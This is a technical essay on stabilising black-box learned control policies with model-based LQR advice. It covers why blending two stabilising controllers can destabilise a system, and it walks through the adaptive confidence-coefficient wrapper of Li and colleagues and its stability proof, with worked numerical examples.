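# Stabilising black-box learned control policies with model-based advice

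## Closed loops, stability and a policy that can only be queried

Control theory is the study of how to choose the inputs of a physical system, such as a motor, a power grid or a walking robot, so that the system behaves as its operator intends. The state, x, is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as positions, speeds and temperatures. The action, u, is the input applied to the system, such as a force or a charging current. A feedback controller, or policy, is a rule that computes each action from the current state. The system and its policy form a closed loop because the action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action.

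For most of the field's history, engineers derived policies from equations. Many now train a neural network instead, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts the policy toward those that earn more reward. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the closed-loop guarantees of the main families of methods. It lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which never builds a model of the system, as "none intrinsic". Such a policy can outperform the engineer's controller in most conditions but still drive the system further and further from its target in a condition that its training did not cover.

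A learned policy is a black box to a user who can only query it for actions. The user often also has a fallback controller, designed from a rough model, that performs worse but has a stability proof. The fallback's action in the current state is called the model-based advice. A wrapper is a rule that determines what to apply based on both controllers' actions. The stability proof covers only the fallback acting alone, so each wrapper needs its own stability argument for the closed loop it creates.

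### A linear model with an unknown remainder

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, write the system as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + f(x(t), u(t)),

where t counts time steps. The matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own and B how actions enter. The designer knows both, typically from approximating the true dynamics near an operating point. The function f, the residual, collects everything the linear model gets wrong, and the designer does not know it. Li and colleagues even let it change from one step to the next. They do restrict its size. The residual vanishes at the target x = 0, and its rate of change has a bound C, its Lipschitz constant: moving the state by a distance d moves the residual by at most C·d. It follows that the model error at a state x is at most C times the distance of x from the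 target.

The standard fallback for such a model is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Set f to zero and charge each step the cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrix Q prices distance from the target and R prices effort. The policy with the lowest total cost is then linear, u = −Kx. To find K, the designer solves the Riccati equation

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

for the matrix P and sets K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. The number xᵀPx is the whole future cost of starting from x. A suitable solution exists if the pair (A, B) is stabilisable, which means that at least one linear feedback brings the state to zero.

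The one-dimensional system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with Q = R = 1, illustrates all of this. Without control, a deviation grows by 20% at every step, so a deviation of 1 becomes 6.2 after ten steps. The Riccati equation reduces to P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0, which gives P ≈ 1.95 and the feedback u = −0.79x. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 0.41x(t), which shrinks a deviation of 1 to about 0.0001 in ten steps.

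Suppose the black-box policy for this system is u = 0.5x. It pushes the state the wrong way, so the closed-loop factor is 1.7 and a state of 1 grows to roughly 202 in ten steps. The policy is crude, but it could result from training in a simulator with the opposite sign convention for u, where the closed-loop factor would be 0.7 and the system would be stable.

### What stability means

The long-run behaviour of a linear loop x(t+1) = Fx(t) depends on the spectral radius of F, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Every trajectory goes to zero if the spectral radius is below 1, and almost every trajectory diverges if it is above 1. When the state is a single number, the spectral radius is the size of the factor, 0.41 or 1.7. When the state has more numbers, it may grow a good deal before it shrinks. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has spectral radius 0.5,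 yet it sends the state (0, 1) to (10, 0.5) in one step. The first coordinate stays at 10 on the second step and then starts to fall.

Exponential stability allows for this. It requires a constant c and a factor γ below 1 such that the distance from the target at time t is at most c·γᵗ times the initial distance. LQR in the running example satisfies this with c = 1 and γ = 0.41. The matrix above requires c to be more than 10 for any γ, since the state starting at (0, 1) still has length 10 after two steps. With γ = 0.7, c must be about 22. Asymptotic stability requires only that a small initial deviation stays small and eventually vanishes, with no guaranteed rate.

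Most stability proofs use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, by an amount that grows with the distance from the target, the loop is asymptotically stable. In the running example, V(x) = 1.95x² works. Each LQR step lowers it by 1.63x², which equals the cost of that step, while each step of the black-box policy multiplies it by 2.89. This technique suits opaque policies because the test compares V before and after a step, without using the formula that produced the action.

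Real systems also face disturbances that do not fade near the target, such as wind or sensor noise. Input-to-state stability allows for these disturbances. It means that the distance from the target stays below the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting point and decays to zero, and the other grows with the largest disturbance. If a disturbance of size at most w is added to the LQR loop, the state ends up within about 1.68w of zero but may not get any closer.

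The residual is a milder error because it shrinks with the state. Suppose it depends on x alone and has Lipschitz constant C. In the worst case, the LQR loop then multiplies the state by 0.41 + C at each step, so it stays exponentially stable as long as C is below 0.59. Most guarantees for a fallback controller rely on a bound like this on the linear model's error.

Safety is a different property from stability. A safe set contains the states that a constraint allows, and a controller is safe if the state never leaves it. The feedback u = −0.2x holds the running example at its starting value forever, so it is safe for the set of states between −1 and 1 but never reaches the target. The matrix loop above converges, but on the first step it violates a constraint that the first coordinate stay below 5.

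Satisfying the constraint now is also not enough because, as Schoellig and colleagues stress, every available action may still lead to a later violation. If u in the running example is limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, the strongest correction takes x from 0.9 to 0.98 and then to 1.08, which violates the constraint. A controller can keep the deviation from growing only from states between −0.5 and 0.5. The loop therefore needs a forward invariant set, meaning that if it starts in the set, it stays there. Safety filters change a proposed action just enough to preserve such a set. They guarantee forward invariance but not necessarily convergence.

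### Why the policy stays frozen, and how it fails

Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, list the usual obstacles to retraining a bad policy: the training data may be unavailable, retraining may cost too much, and any change to an approved policy may require a new round of validation. Regulators reinforce the last obstacle. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, applies only to models "frozen" at the time of approval and does not cover reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) has since proposed a new issue that covers reinforcement learning, with comments due by August 12.

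Conditions also change while a policy is in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies these changes by the part of the problem they affect, including the starting states, the dynamics, the reward and the way the policy runs (for instance, with its outputs rounded to coarse steps). A changed reward cannot destabilise a frozen policy, because it doesn't affect the policy's actions, but the other three changes can.

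Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) show how sharp the failure can be in *Right Goal, Wrong Body*. They took π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and changed only how the simulated arm responded to commands. Success across eight tasks fell from 0.99 to 0.19 when commands arrived 400 milliseconds late, to 0.16 when every command had three times its usual effect, and to zero when the command axes were rotated by 90 degrees. Their remedy leaves the policy frozen. It fits a model of the altered arm from random movements and corrects the policy's commands to reproduce the intended motion. In separate tests, this raised success under the 400-millisecond delay from 0.16 to 0.90. They offer no stability proof for the method.

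The same changes also affect the fallback. If the effect of u triples in the running example, the LQR feedback multiplies the state by about −1.18 at each step, so the state overshoots zero by more each time. One step of delay alone raises the spectral radius from 0.41 to 0.89, and two steps raise it to 1.10. A known stability guarantee therefore holds only for model errors within some bound.

Testing a policy before deployment helps to a degree. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a certification method for industrial processes, clears a trained policy, rejects it or abstains, with a conventional controller as the fallback. In simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant, its rate of wrong clearances was 4.4%, against 8.6% for the best competing method. But a clearance cannot cover changes that happen after it is given. A wrapper may be able to handle them because it acts at every step.

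### How much access a wrapper needs

Proposals differ in what they require of the black-box policy, and so in where they can be used. The least demanding need only the policy's action for the current state at each step. Li and colleagues work under this restriction, and on a single run of the system without practice episodes. In the running example, the policy returns the action 0.5 at x = 1. The user can compute from the model that the next state would be 1.7, but learns nothing about how the policy behaves in other states.

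A user who holds a copy of the policy can also query it in simulated states. Feeding each state the model predicts back into the policy gives 1, 1.7, 2.89, 4.91, 8.35, so the user can see the divergence before the real system has moved. But the copy has to run faster than the control loop, and the simulated states are only as accurate as the model's A and B.

Some wrappers need a value estimate as well. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that will follow from a state or an action. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines such a critic with a fallback policy and proves that the combination inherits the fallback's ability to reach the goal. The proof requires the critic's output to have a finite upper bound, which clipping can enforce at deployment without retraining. This method cannot be used if the vendor supplies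 only actions. Neither can the scheme of Hossain and colleagues, which steers a frozen policy toward a revised objective. It weights the policy's action by the spread of its action distribution, so it needs access to that distribution.

According to Li and colleagues, earlier work on reinforcement learning with stability guarantees commonly assumed that the designer could update the policy during training. One alternative was to assume that the learned action always stays within a fixed distance of a stabilising controller's action. The running example violates that assumption because the gap between 0.5x and −0.79x is 1.29 times the size of the state, so it grows without limit as the state grows.

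### Measuring the price of caution

If stability were the only aim, the user could discard the black-box policy and run the fallback. The reason to keep the policy is that it may achieve a lower cost. Suppose the true residual in the running example is f = 0.5x, so the true system is x(t+1) = 1.7x + u. The LQR feedback designed for a coefficient of 1.2 still converges, multiplying the state by about 0.91 at each step, and its total cost from a starting state of 1 is 9.14. The best controller for the true system has a cost of 3.20, and a policy trained on that system might come close to this. Li and colleagues report a similar trade-off for a pole balanced on a cart, where two trained policies had lower costs than LQR when the pole started near upright, but LQR did better when it started far over.

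The gap is usually expressed as regret or as a competitive ratio. Regret, here 5.94, is the controller's cost minus the best cost achievable in hindsight. The competitive ratio is the controller's cost divided by that best cost, in the worst case over everything the controller did not know in advance. The quotient is 2.85 with f = 0.5x and 1.29 with f = −0.5x, so the competitive ratio of this LQR controller over residuals of that size is at least 2.85. Starting ten times further from the origin multiplies the regret by a hundred and leaves the quotient unchanged.

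The two measures are linked to stability. Every time step the state spends away from the target adds to the cost, so a controller whose state does not converge to the target accumulates infinite cost. If the best cost in hindsight is finite, a finite competitive ratio therefore implies that the state converges.

### Advice that may be wrong

The idea of giving a controller unreliable advice and judging it by its worst-case ratio came from the study of online algorithms in computer science. These algorithms must make decisions before they have all their input. In the ski rental problem, for example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, but does not know how long the season will last. A skier who rents for nine days and then buys needs no forecast and pays at most 19, when buying at the start would have cost 10, so the worst-case ratio is 1.9.

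The skier may also have a machine-learned forecast of the season's length. A skier who follows it pays the optimal cost when it is correct. If it wrongly predicts a short season, the skier keeps renting and the ratio has no bound. A hedged rule is to buy on day 5 if the forecast is ten days or more and on day 20 otherwise. Its ratio is at most 1.4 when the forecast is correct and at most 2.9 for any forecast. Caching has the same structure. A full memory must discard an item to make room for a new one, and the advice predicts when each item will next be needed.

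*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) gives the standard names for these two numbers. Consistency is the worst ratio when the advice is accurate, and robustness is the worst ratio over all advice. (Control engineers use "robustness" to mean tolerance of model errors.) Researchers have applied both measures to many other problems, including control. For linear systems, an early proposal took a weighted average of LQR and a controller that relies on learned predictions. The weight on the learned side, between 0 and 1, is the confidence coefficient λ.

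The second demand is much harder to meet in control. A skier who buys too early loses the price of the skis once, but a bad control action also worsens the state from which every later action starts. After one step of u = 0.5x from x = 1, even a perfect controller incurs a loss of 5.64 in bringing the state back, compared with 0.32 after one step of LQR. After ten steps of u = 0.5x, the loss is about 79,000. No fixed bound on the loss can hold unless the wrapper limits the black-box policy's influence early enough. Li and colleagues limit it with a λ that can fall during operation but never rise.

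## Why averaging two stabilising controllers can destabilise the system

The simplest wrapper fixes the confidence coefficient λ and applies λ times the black-box action plus 1 − λ times the model-based advice. In the running example, the LQR loop multiplies the state by 0.41 and the black-box loop multiplies it by 1.7, so the blend multiplies it by 0.41 + 1.29λ and is stable for any λ below about 0.46. If the black-box policy were linear and stabilising, its factor would lie between −1 and 1, as would any average of the two factors, so every blend would be stable. But with more than one state variable, two controllers can each stabilise the system while their average makes it diverge.

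### Two stable loops with an unstable average

Let A = B = I, with two state variables that each have their own input. A linear controller u = −Kx then gives the closed-loop matrix F = I − K, so the designer can obtain any F by choosing K. Let F₁ have rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let F₂ have rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both matrices are triangular, so their eigenvalues are their diagonal entries and both spectral radii are 0.5.

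The average of F₁ and F₂ has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) and eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5. From the state (1, 1), the averaged controller moves the system to (1.5, 1.5), then to (2.25, 2.25), and after ten steps both coordinates are near 58. The first controller alone would have brought them to 0.04 and 0.001 in the same ten steps.

Under F₁, the second variable affects the first but not the reverse, so a deviation passes through once and dies out. Under F₂, the first affects the second instead. The average contains both couplings at half strength, so the two variables amplify each other in a feedback loop that neither controller creates on its own.

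With weight λ on the second controller, the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 2√(λ(1 − λ)), so the blend is stable only when λ is below about 0.067 or above about 0.933. The set of stabilising gains is therefore not convex, because it contains K₁ and K₂ but not the whole straight segment between them. This happens because the spectral radius is not a convex function of the matrix entries, which here vary linearly with λ. *Stability Optimization for Polynomials and Matrices* explains that this non-convexity also makes good feedback gains harder to find.

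### Switching instead of averaging

A wrapper could avoid the average by applying one controller at a time. For these two matrices, alternating at every step is worse. The product F₂F₁ has rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4.25) and a spectral radius of 4.49, which amounts to growth by a factor of 2.12 per step, against 1.5 for the average. Longer holds change the outcome:

| Steps on each controller before switching | Spectral radius over one full cycle |
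|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

Following a single deviation under F₁ shows why the table looks as it does. The state (0, 1) goes to (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.13), (1, 0.06) and (0.63, 0.03). Switching to F₂ in the first few steps feeds the first coordinate back into the second while the first is still large. After five steps the loop has shrunk every possible state to at most 0.63 of its original length, so a switch can no longer do harm.

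The same reasoning applies to any set of exponentially stable loops with constants c and γ, because a hold of τ steps multiplies the deviation by at most c·γ^τ. Any switching pattern converges if every hold is long enough to make this factor less than 1, and control engineers call the minimum such hold the dwell time. This result is of limited use to a wrapper, because the user does not know c and γ for the black-box policy, and if the policy is unstable, a longer hold lets the state grow further.

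Hespanha and Morse (2002), in *Switching between stabilizing controllers*, removed the waiting time for linear systems. They showed that if every linear controller in a family stabilises a known linear process, the designer can choose realisations that keep the loop stable under every switching sequence. A realisation is a set of internal variables and update equations that produces a given input-output behaviour, and one behaviour has many realisations. The two gains above have no internal variables, which is why their actions jump at each switch. Suitable internal variables change what happens just after a switch without changing how each controller responds when it runs alone. But the designer needs the equations of every controller to choose these realisations. A policy that only returns actions does not provide them, and a neural network is generally not linear.

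### A bad partner for almost every controller

Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues (2022) extends this result beyond a single pair of controllers. Suppose B is a square matrix of full rank and the system has more than one state variable. Then for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, and any linear controller K₁ with A − BK₁ ≠ 0, there is a stabilising linear controller K₂ such that λK₂ + (1 − λ)K₁ is unstable.

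The condition on B means that there are as many independent inputs as state variables. Every closed-loop matrix F then comes from some gain, namely K = B⁻¹(A − F), so the proof can construct F₂ directly. Suppose first that F₁ has a non-zero entry off the diagonal. It may as well be above the diagonal, since otherwise one can transpose all the matrices. The construction has four steps:

1. Put a number β between 0 and 1 in every diagonal position of F₂ and zeros everywhere above. All eigenvalues of F₂ then equal β, whatever stands below the diagonal.
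2. Below the diagonal, enter F₁'s own entries multiplied by −(1 − λ)/λ. They cancel in the blend, which becomes upper triangular.
3. Add a number s to F₂ at the mirror image of F₁'s non-zero entry. The blend now has a coupling in both directions, like the average in the two-matrix example.
4. The determinant of the blend changes linearly with s, and it equals the product of the eigenvalues. Choose s so that its size is at least 2ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. At least one eigenvalue then has size 2 or more.

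The determinant formula in the published proof leaves out F₁'s diagonal entries. The argument still works if one picks β so that no diagonal entry of the blend is zero.

The opening example follows this recipe with λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 and s = 2, which is enough for instability although the determinant is still small. With s = −7.5, the determinant is 4 and the spectral radius is 2. F₂ has eigenvalues of 0.5 in both cases, so its spectral radius does not reveal the instability of the blend. Even a fixed weight of 1% on the second controller gives an unstable blend when s = 13. For any given pair with a stabilising fallback, a small enough positive λ keeps the blend stable, but how small depends on the black-box policy's gains, which the user does not know.

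If F₁ is diagonal, there is no coupling to mirror, and Li and colleagues handle this case separately in Lemma 3. For F₁ with diagonal entries a > b, they take F₂ to be 4/(λ(1 − λ)(a − b)) times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The square of F₂ is zero, so the second loop brings any state to the target in two steps, though the first step can move the state a long way.

Two uncoupled copies of the running example provide a test. Q weights deviations by 1 in the first copy and by 10 in the second. LQR then gives F₁ diagonal entries of 0.41 and 0.10. For λ = 0.5, the lemma's multiple is about 52, and the blend has a spectral radius of 2.1. A multiple of 10 would be enough to make the blend unstable.

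### The exception that the theorem leaves out

The lemma's multiple has a − b in its denominator, so it grows without limit as the two entries approach each other and is undefined when they are equal. Lemma 3 therefore excludes every F₁ that is a multiple of the identity, γI. Theorem 1 excludes only F₁ = 0, and it is false when F₁ = γI with γ ≠ 0.

To see this, let F₁ = 0.5I and let F₂ be any matrix with spectral radius below 1. Every vector is an eigenvector of F₁, so the eigenvalues of the blend are exactly λμ + 0.5(1 − λ), where μ ranges over the eigenvalues of F₂. Each has absolute value at most λ|μ| + 0.5(1 − λ), which is below 1 because |μ| < 1, so every blend of the two controllers is stable. The same calculation works for F₁ = γI with any γ between −1 and 1. Theorem 1 becomes correct if it assumes that A − BK₁ is not a multiple of the identity.

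Such matrices arise in ordinary LQR designs. If Q weights both copies of the running example equally, LQR gives F₁ = 0.41I. For the system in the opening example, where A = B = I, LQR with Q = R = I gives F₁ = 0.38I, so blending that fallback with F₂ is safe at every λ. This protection disappears as soon as the designer weights the two states differently.

Li's doctoral thesis, *Learning-Augmented Control and Decision-Making* (2023), repeats the theorem and the lemma with the same mismatch. The abstract of the journal version, *Certifying Black-Box Policies With Stability for Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), again states a general negative result and mentions no exception.

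The exception exists because the two loops share a quadratic Lyapunov function. Every stable linear loop has such a function, V, which falls at each step. Here F₁ is γI, which multiplies every quadratic function by γ², so any V that proves F₂ is stable also falls under F₁. V is convex, so its value at an average of two states is at most the average of its values at those states. It therefore falls under the blend too, even if λ changes from step to step. By the same argument, it is safe to blend any two linear loops that share a quadratic Lyapunov function. The matrices F₁ and F₂ of the opening example cannot share one, because their average is unstable.

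This argument does not carry over to nonlinear policies, whose Lyapunov functions need not be convex. Averaging can then fail even in the one-dimensional running example. Suppose the black-box policy applies u = 3.8x when the size of x is at least 1 but below 5, and u = −1.2x otherwise. It multiplies the state by 5 in the middle range and sends every other state to zero, so it reaches the target from anywhere in at most two steps. If it is averaged equally with LQR, a state of 1 goes to 2.7, 7.3, 1.5, 4.0, 10.9 and 2.2, and never falls below 1. Averaging weakens the large correction that undoes the policy's first step. The policy is artificial, but it shows that neither having only one state variable nor using a fallback of the form γI guarantees stability when the black-box policy is a neural network.

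### Fewer inputs than states

Few physical systems have an input for every state variable. The cart-pole system, in which a cart balances a pole, has four state variables and one input, a force, so Theorem 1 does not cover it. Averaging is always safe for linear controllers with one input and two state variables. The two coefficients of the characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the closed-loop eigenvalues, depend linearly on the gains, and the coefficient pairs that give stability fill a triangle, which is convex.

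Three state variables are enough for the problem to return. One example is a delay line whose input appears at the output three steps later, y(t+3) = u(t). One controller applies 2.7y(t+2) − 2.43y(t+1) + 0.729y(t), which makes all three eigenvalues 0.9. The other reverses the signs of the first and last terms, which makes them all −0.9. Averaging the controllers cancels those terms and leaves y(t+3) = −2.43y(t+1), so deviations grow by a factor of about 1.56 per step. Averaging can therefore destabilise a system even without the theorem's assumption about B, which simplifies the proof.

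### What the positive results assume

Several researchers have blended controllers successfully by assuming more about them. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, combine a deep reinforcement learning policy with an H-infinity controller, which is designed to limit the worst-case effect of disturbances. They assume that the two actions differ by at most a constant, C_π, in every state. The blend is then equivalent to the H-infinity controller with an added disturbance of at most λC_π at its input, and input-to-state stability keeps the deviation bounded. With LQR as the stabilising controller in the running example, the state would end up within about 1.68λC_π of the target, which is a weaker result than convergence.

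Li and colleagues object that two policies may behave entirely differently when the state is large, and that there is little reason to combine them if they are already similar. The first objection is more serious. Actuator limits automatically bound the gap between the two policies' actions, since neither controller can exceed them, but they also shrink the region where the fallback works, as the limit of 0.1 did in the running example. The second objection seems hasty, because a gap that is bounded everywhere can still be large compared with the actions needed near the target, so the policies' costs can still differ meaningfully.

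The earlier proposal for linear systems with predicted disturbances avoids this problem because both controllers contain the same feedback term, −Kx. As Li describes it, the learned component predicts disturbances and does not supply its own feedback rule. The parameter λ scales only the term that uses these predictions, so the closed-loop matrix is A − BK for every λ. Bad predictions can add a disturbance but cannot change the eigenvalues. This argument does not extend to an arbitrary black-box policy, which may not contain the −Kx term.

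A user who knows both gains can also check the blend directly. *Maximal unidirectional perturbation bounds for stability of polynomials and matrices* credits Bialas with necessary and sufficient conditions for all convex combinations of two stable matrices to be stable. In *Learning to Control Using a Convex Combination of Controllers*, Kumar and Ramadge (2021) adjust the weight between an aggressive and a conservative controller during operation, using derivatives of the spectral radius to keep the loop stable. They tested the method numerically on following a sinusoidal reference. The method needs both feedback gains as well as estimates of A and B, and they acknowledge in their slides that the spectral radius is neither convex nor smooth.

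Shen, Wierman and Qu (2024), in *Combining model-based controller and ML advice via convex reparameterization*, rewrite both controllers in coordinates where the stable controllers form a convex set. Li and colleagues instead average the actions directly and rely on their decreasing λ to phase out a black-box policy that has not brought the state to the target.

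## Lowering confidence in the learned policy over time: the algorithm and its stability proof

The adaptive λ-confident policy of Li and colleagues removes the need to find a fixed λ that keeps the loop stable. It starts at λ = 1, lowers λ at every step and ends with the LQR fallback acting alone. Some intermediate blends may be unstable, but the system uses them for only a limited number of steps.

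### One step of the algorithm

The user supplies A, B, Q and R, which determine the LQR gain K, and a step size α above zero. At time 0 the wrapper sets λ to 1 and applies the black-box action unchanged. At every later time it does the following:

1. If the state is exactly zero, keep the previous λ and go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, compute a proposed coefficient λ′ from the states so far and the actions up to the previous step.
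3. If λ′ is positive and the previous λ is greater than α, set λ to the smaller of λ′ and the previous λ minus α. If either condition fails, set λ to 0.
4. Ask the black-box policy for its action û in the current state x, and apply λû − (1 − λ)Kx.

Away from zero, λ therefore falls by at least α per step until it reaches 0, and it then stays there. The proposal λ′ can speed up the descent but cannot slow it down. The stability proof does not depend on where λ′ comes from, so it also covers setting λ′ = 1 at every step, which gives the slowest descent the algorithm allows.

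### Learning λ from past states and actions

The formula for λ′ comes from the earlier proposal for linear systems with predicted disturbances, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) made in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*. The system is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), and the controller receives forecasts ŵ of the disturbances w. Write F = A − BK for the LQR loop and H = R + BᵀPB. If the forecasts were correct, the best action at time t would be

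u(t) = −Kx(t) − H⁻¹Bᵀ Σ (Fᵀ)^(τ−t) P ŵ(τ), summed over τ from t onwards.

The second term corrects in advance for what is coming, and powers of F discount the more distant disturbances. The controller multiplies this term by λ. Its self-tuning version picks, at each step, the λ that would have worked best so far, which is the λ that minimises

Σ ψ(s)ᵀ BH⁻¹Bᵀ ψ(s), where ψ(s) = Σ (Fᵀ)^(τ−s) P (w(τ) − λŵ(τ)).

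Here s runs over the past steps and τ runs from s to the most recent one. The formula is a least-squares fit of the observed disturbances to the forecasts. If every forecast is twice the true disturbance, the fit gives λ = 0.5. Because λ does not affect the closed-loop matrix in this setting, it need not decrease over time and can rise again after a run of poor forecasts.

A black-box policy supplies actions and no forecasts, so the 2022 algorithm needs two substitutions. The first treats the gap between the black-box action and the LQR action, û + Kx, as if it were a correction for forecast residuals, and works backwards from the gap to the forecasts. The second concerns the quantity to compare them with. The ideal comparison would use the residuals along the optimal trajectory, which nobody observes. Li and colleagues use the residuals on the actual trajectory instead, that is, the part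 of each move that the linear model failed to predict. The result is

λ′ = Σ [Σ (Fᵀ)^(τ−s) P (Ax(τ) + Bu(τ) − x(τ+1))]ᵀ B(û(s) + Kx(s)) ÷ Σ (û(s) + Kx(s))ᵀ (BH⁻¹)† B(û(s) + Kx(s)),

where † marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The printed formula has a slip. Its numerator starts at s = 1 and its denominator at s = 0, so at time 1 the numerator is an empty sum, λ′ is zero and the wrapper discards every policy after one step. Starting both sums at 0, as in the 2021 rule, cures this.

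In one dimension, the formula at time 1 reduces to −P·f(0) divided by H·(û(0) + Kx(0)), with P = 1.95 and H = 2.95 in the running example. Suppose the true residual is f = 0.3x, so the system is x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t). The residual drives the state away from the target, so a helpful policy would push back harder than LQR does. The black-box policy u = 0.5x also pushes the state away from the target, so λ′ is −0.15 and the wrapper drops the policy immediately.

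The formula can assign too little confidence to a good policy. The best policy for this true system is u = −1.09x, but it gets only λ′ = 0.68 after one step, because the numerator contains a single observed residual while the policy's correction accounts for all the future ones. A step later the estimate rises to 0.77, but λ can only fall, so with α = 0.1 it drops to 0.58. The wrapper therefore uses the best policy for eight steps instead of the ten that α alone would allow.

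If the linear model is exact, the residual is zero, so the numerator is also zero and the wrapper drops any policy that differs from LQR as soon as it can. This is reasonable, since no policy can beat LQR on an exact linear model with a quadratic cost.

### The premises of the theorem

Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues states that the adaptive policy is exponentially stabilising for the true, nonlinear system. It rests on four premises.

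The pair (A, B) must be stabilisable. LQR then produces a closed-loop matrix F with spectral radius below 1, and there are constants C_F and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that Fᵗ stretches no vector by a factor of more than C_F·ρᵗ. In the running example, C_F = 1 and ρ = 0.41.

The residual must be zero at the target, because otherwise the state could not stay there under a controller that applies zero action at that point. Wind, sensor noise and vehicles arriving at a charging station all violate this assumption, and input-to-state stability is then the most one can hope for.

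The third premise limits the residual's Lipschitz constant:

C < (1 − ρ) / (C_F(1 + ‖K‖)).

Here ‖K‖ is the largest factor by which K stretches any vector. For the running example, the limit is 0.59/1.79, or about 0.33. The earlier limit of 0.59 applied to a residual that depends only on the state. If the residual also depends on the action, both contribute to the model error, and a state of size 1 comes with an LQR action of size 0.79.

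The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With f = 0.5x the constant is 0.5, well over the limit, yet LQR still stabilises the system, multiplying the state by 0.91 per step. The condition is also less strict than some earlier ones. Li and colleagues cite a convergence guarantee for training a policy from a linear starting point, which requires a constant of order σ²(1 − ρ)⁸/(κ⁹C_F¹⁵), where σ is a lower bound on the weights in Q and R, and κ is the largest of 2, ‖A‖ and ‖B‖. For the running example, that is about 0.00003 times an unspecified factor.

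The allowed Lipschitz constant is much smaller for loops in which the state can grow before it shrinks. For the earlier loop with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), and with A = B = I, choosing ρ = 0.75 gives a C_F of about 18. Since ‖K‖ is about 10, the allowed constant is roughly 0.001. A designer who wants tolerance to model error therefore has reason to avoid such fallbacks, even if their long-run decay is fast.

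Finally, the black-box policy must have a finite consistency error ε, meaning that its action differs from the best action in hindsight by at most ε times the size of the state. The theorem sets no upper limit on ε, so it covers very bad policies, but the gap must still shrink along with the state near the target. The policy u = 0.5x + 0.01 fails this condition because its action is still 0.01 at x = 0. A policy that can only apply full force to the left or right, like the cart-pole agents in the paper's experiments, also fails. With such policies, the state may still converge once the fallback takes over, but no single constant bounds how far the state strays relative to its starting distance from the target. For example, a start at 0.000001 can lead to a deviation of 0.01.

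### LQR alone on the true system

The first half of the proof, Lemma 4, shows that under the same limit on C, the LQR fallback stabilises the true system on its own, even though it was designed without accounting for the residual.

Under LQR the true system moves by x(t+1) = Fx(t) + f(x(t), −Kx(t)). Unrolling this from the start gives

x(t) = Fᵗx(0) + Σ F^(t−1−τ) f(x(τ), −Kx(τ)), summed over τ from 0 to t − 1.

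So the state is what the linear loop would have left of the initial deviation, plus what it has left of every model error since. Each model error has size at most C(1 + ‖K‖) times the state at that moment, and F then shrinks it at the rate ρ. The errors depend on earlier states, which contain still earlier errors, so they compound. Summing them step by step gives

‖x(t)‖ ≤ C_F·γᵗ·‖x(0)‖, with γ = ρ + C_F·C(1 + ‖K‖).

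The premise on C is equivalent to γ < 1. The guaranteed decay slows as C grows. In the running example γ = 0.41 + 1.79C, so the decay factor per step rises from 0.41 at C = 0 to 0.77 at C = 0.2 and 0.94 at C = 0.3.

The same argument applies to the difference between two LQR trajectories that start from different states, because the Lipschitz constant limits how much the residual can differ between two points. The trajectories approach each other at the rate γ, and the second half of the proof depends on this.

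### The blended phase

To bound the state while λ is positive, the proof compares the real run with hypothetical runs that switch to LQR early. Run τ uses the wrapper for the first τ steps and LQR from then on. Run 0 is pure LQR, which Lemma 4 already bounds, and run t matches the real run up to time t. The difference between run t and run 0 is the sum of the differences between neighbouring runs (run 1 minus run 0, run 2 minus run 1, and so on). This is called a telescoping sum because the intermediate terms cancel.

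Runs τ and τ + 1 coincide up to time τ, when one applies the blend and the other applies LQR. Both follow LQR from the next step, so their difference shrinks at the rate γ. Comparing the two runs therefore only requires a bound on the effect of that one action.

Let D be the largest gap between the black-box action and the LQR action, relative to the size of the state. The blend differs from LQR by at most λD‖x‖, which changes the next state by at most λD(‖B‖ + C)‖x‖. Li and colleagues reach a similar bound through the optimal policy. They use ε to bound the distance from the black-box action to the optimal one, and a separate theorem to bound the distance from the optimal action to the LQR one. That theorem requires C to be below further constants. The statement of the stability result omits these conditions, and stability does not require them. By Lemma 4, the cost of LQR is at most a constant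 times ‖x‖², and the cost of the optimal policy is no higher. Since the cost penalises every action, the optimal action is at most a constant times ‖x‖. D is therefore finite whenever ε is.

Put μ = C_F·D(‖B‖ + C). Adding up the neighbouring differences, with λ replaced by its maximum of 1, gives

‖x(t)‖ ≤ C_F·γᵗ·‖x(0)‖ + μ Σ γ^(t−τ−1)‖x(τ)‖,

and the solution of this recursion is ‖x(t)‖ ≤ C_F(γ + μ)ᵗ‖x(0)‖. The running example meets it with equality while λ = 1, since γ = 0.41, μ = 1.29 and the black-box loop multiplies the state by 1.7.

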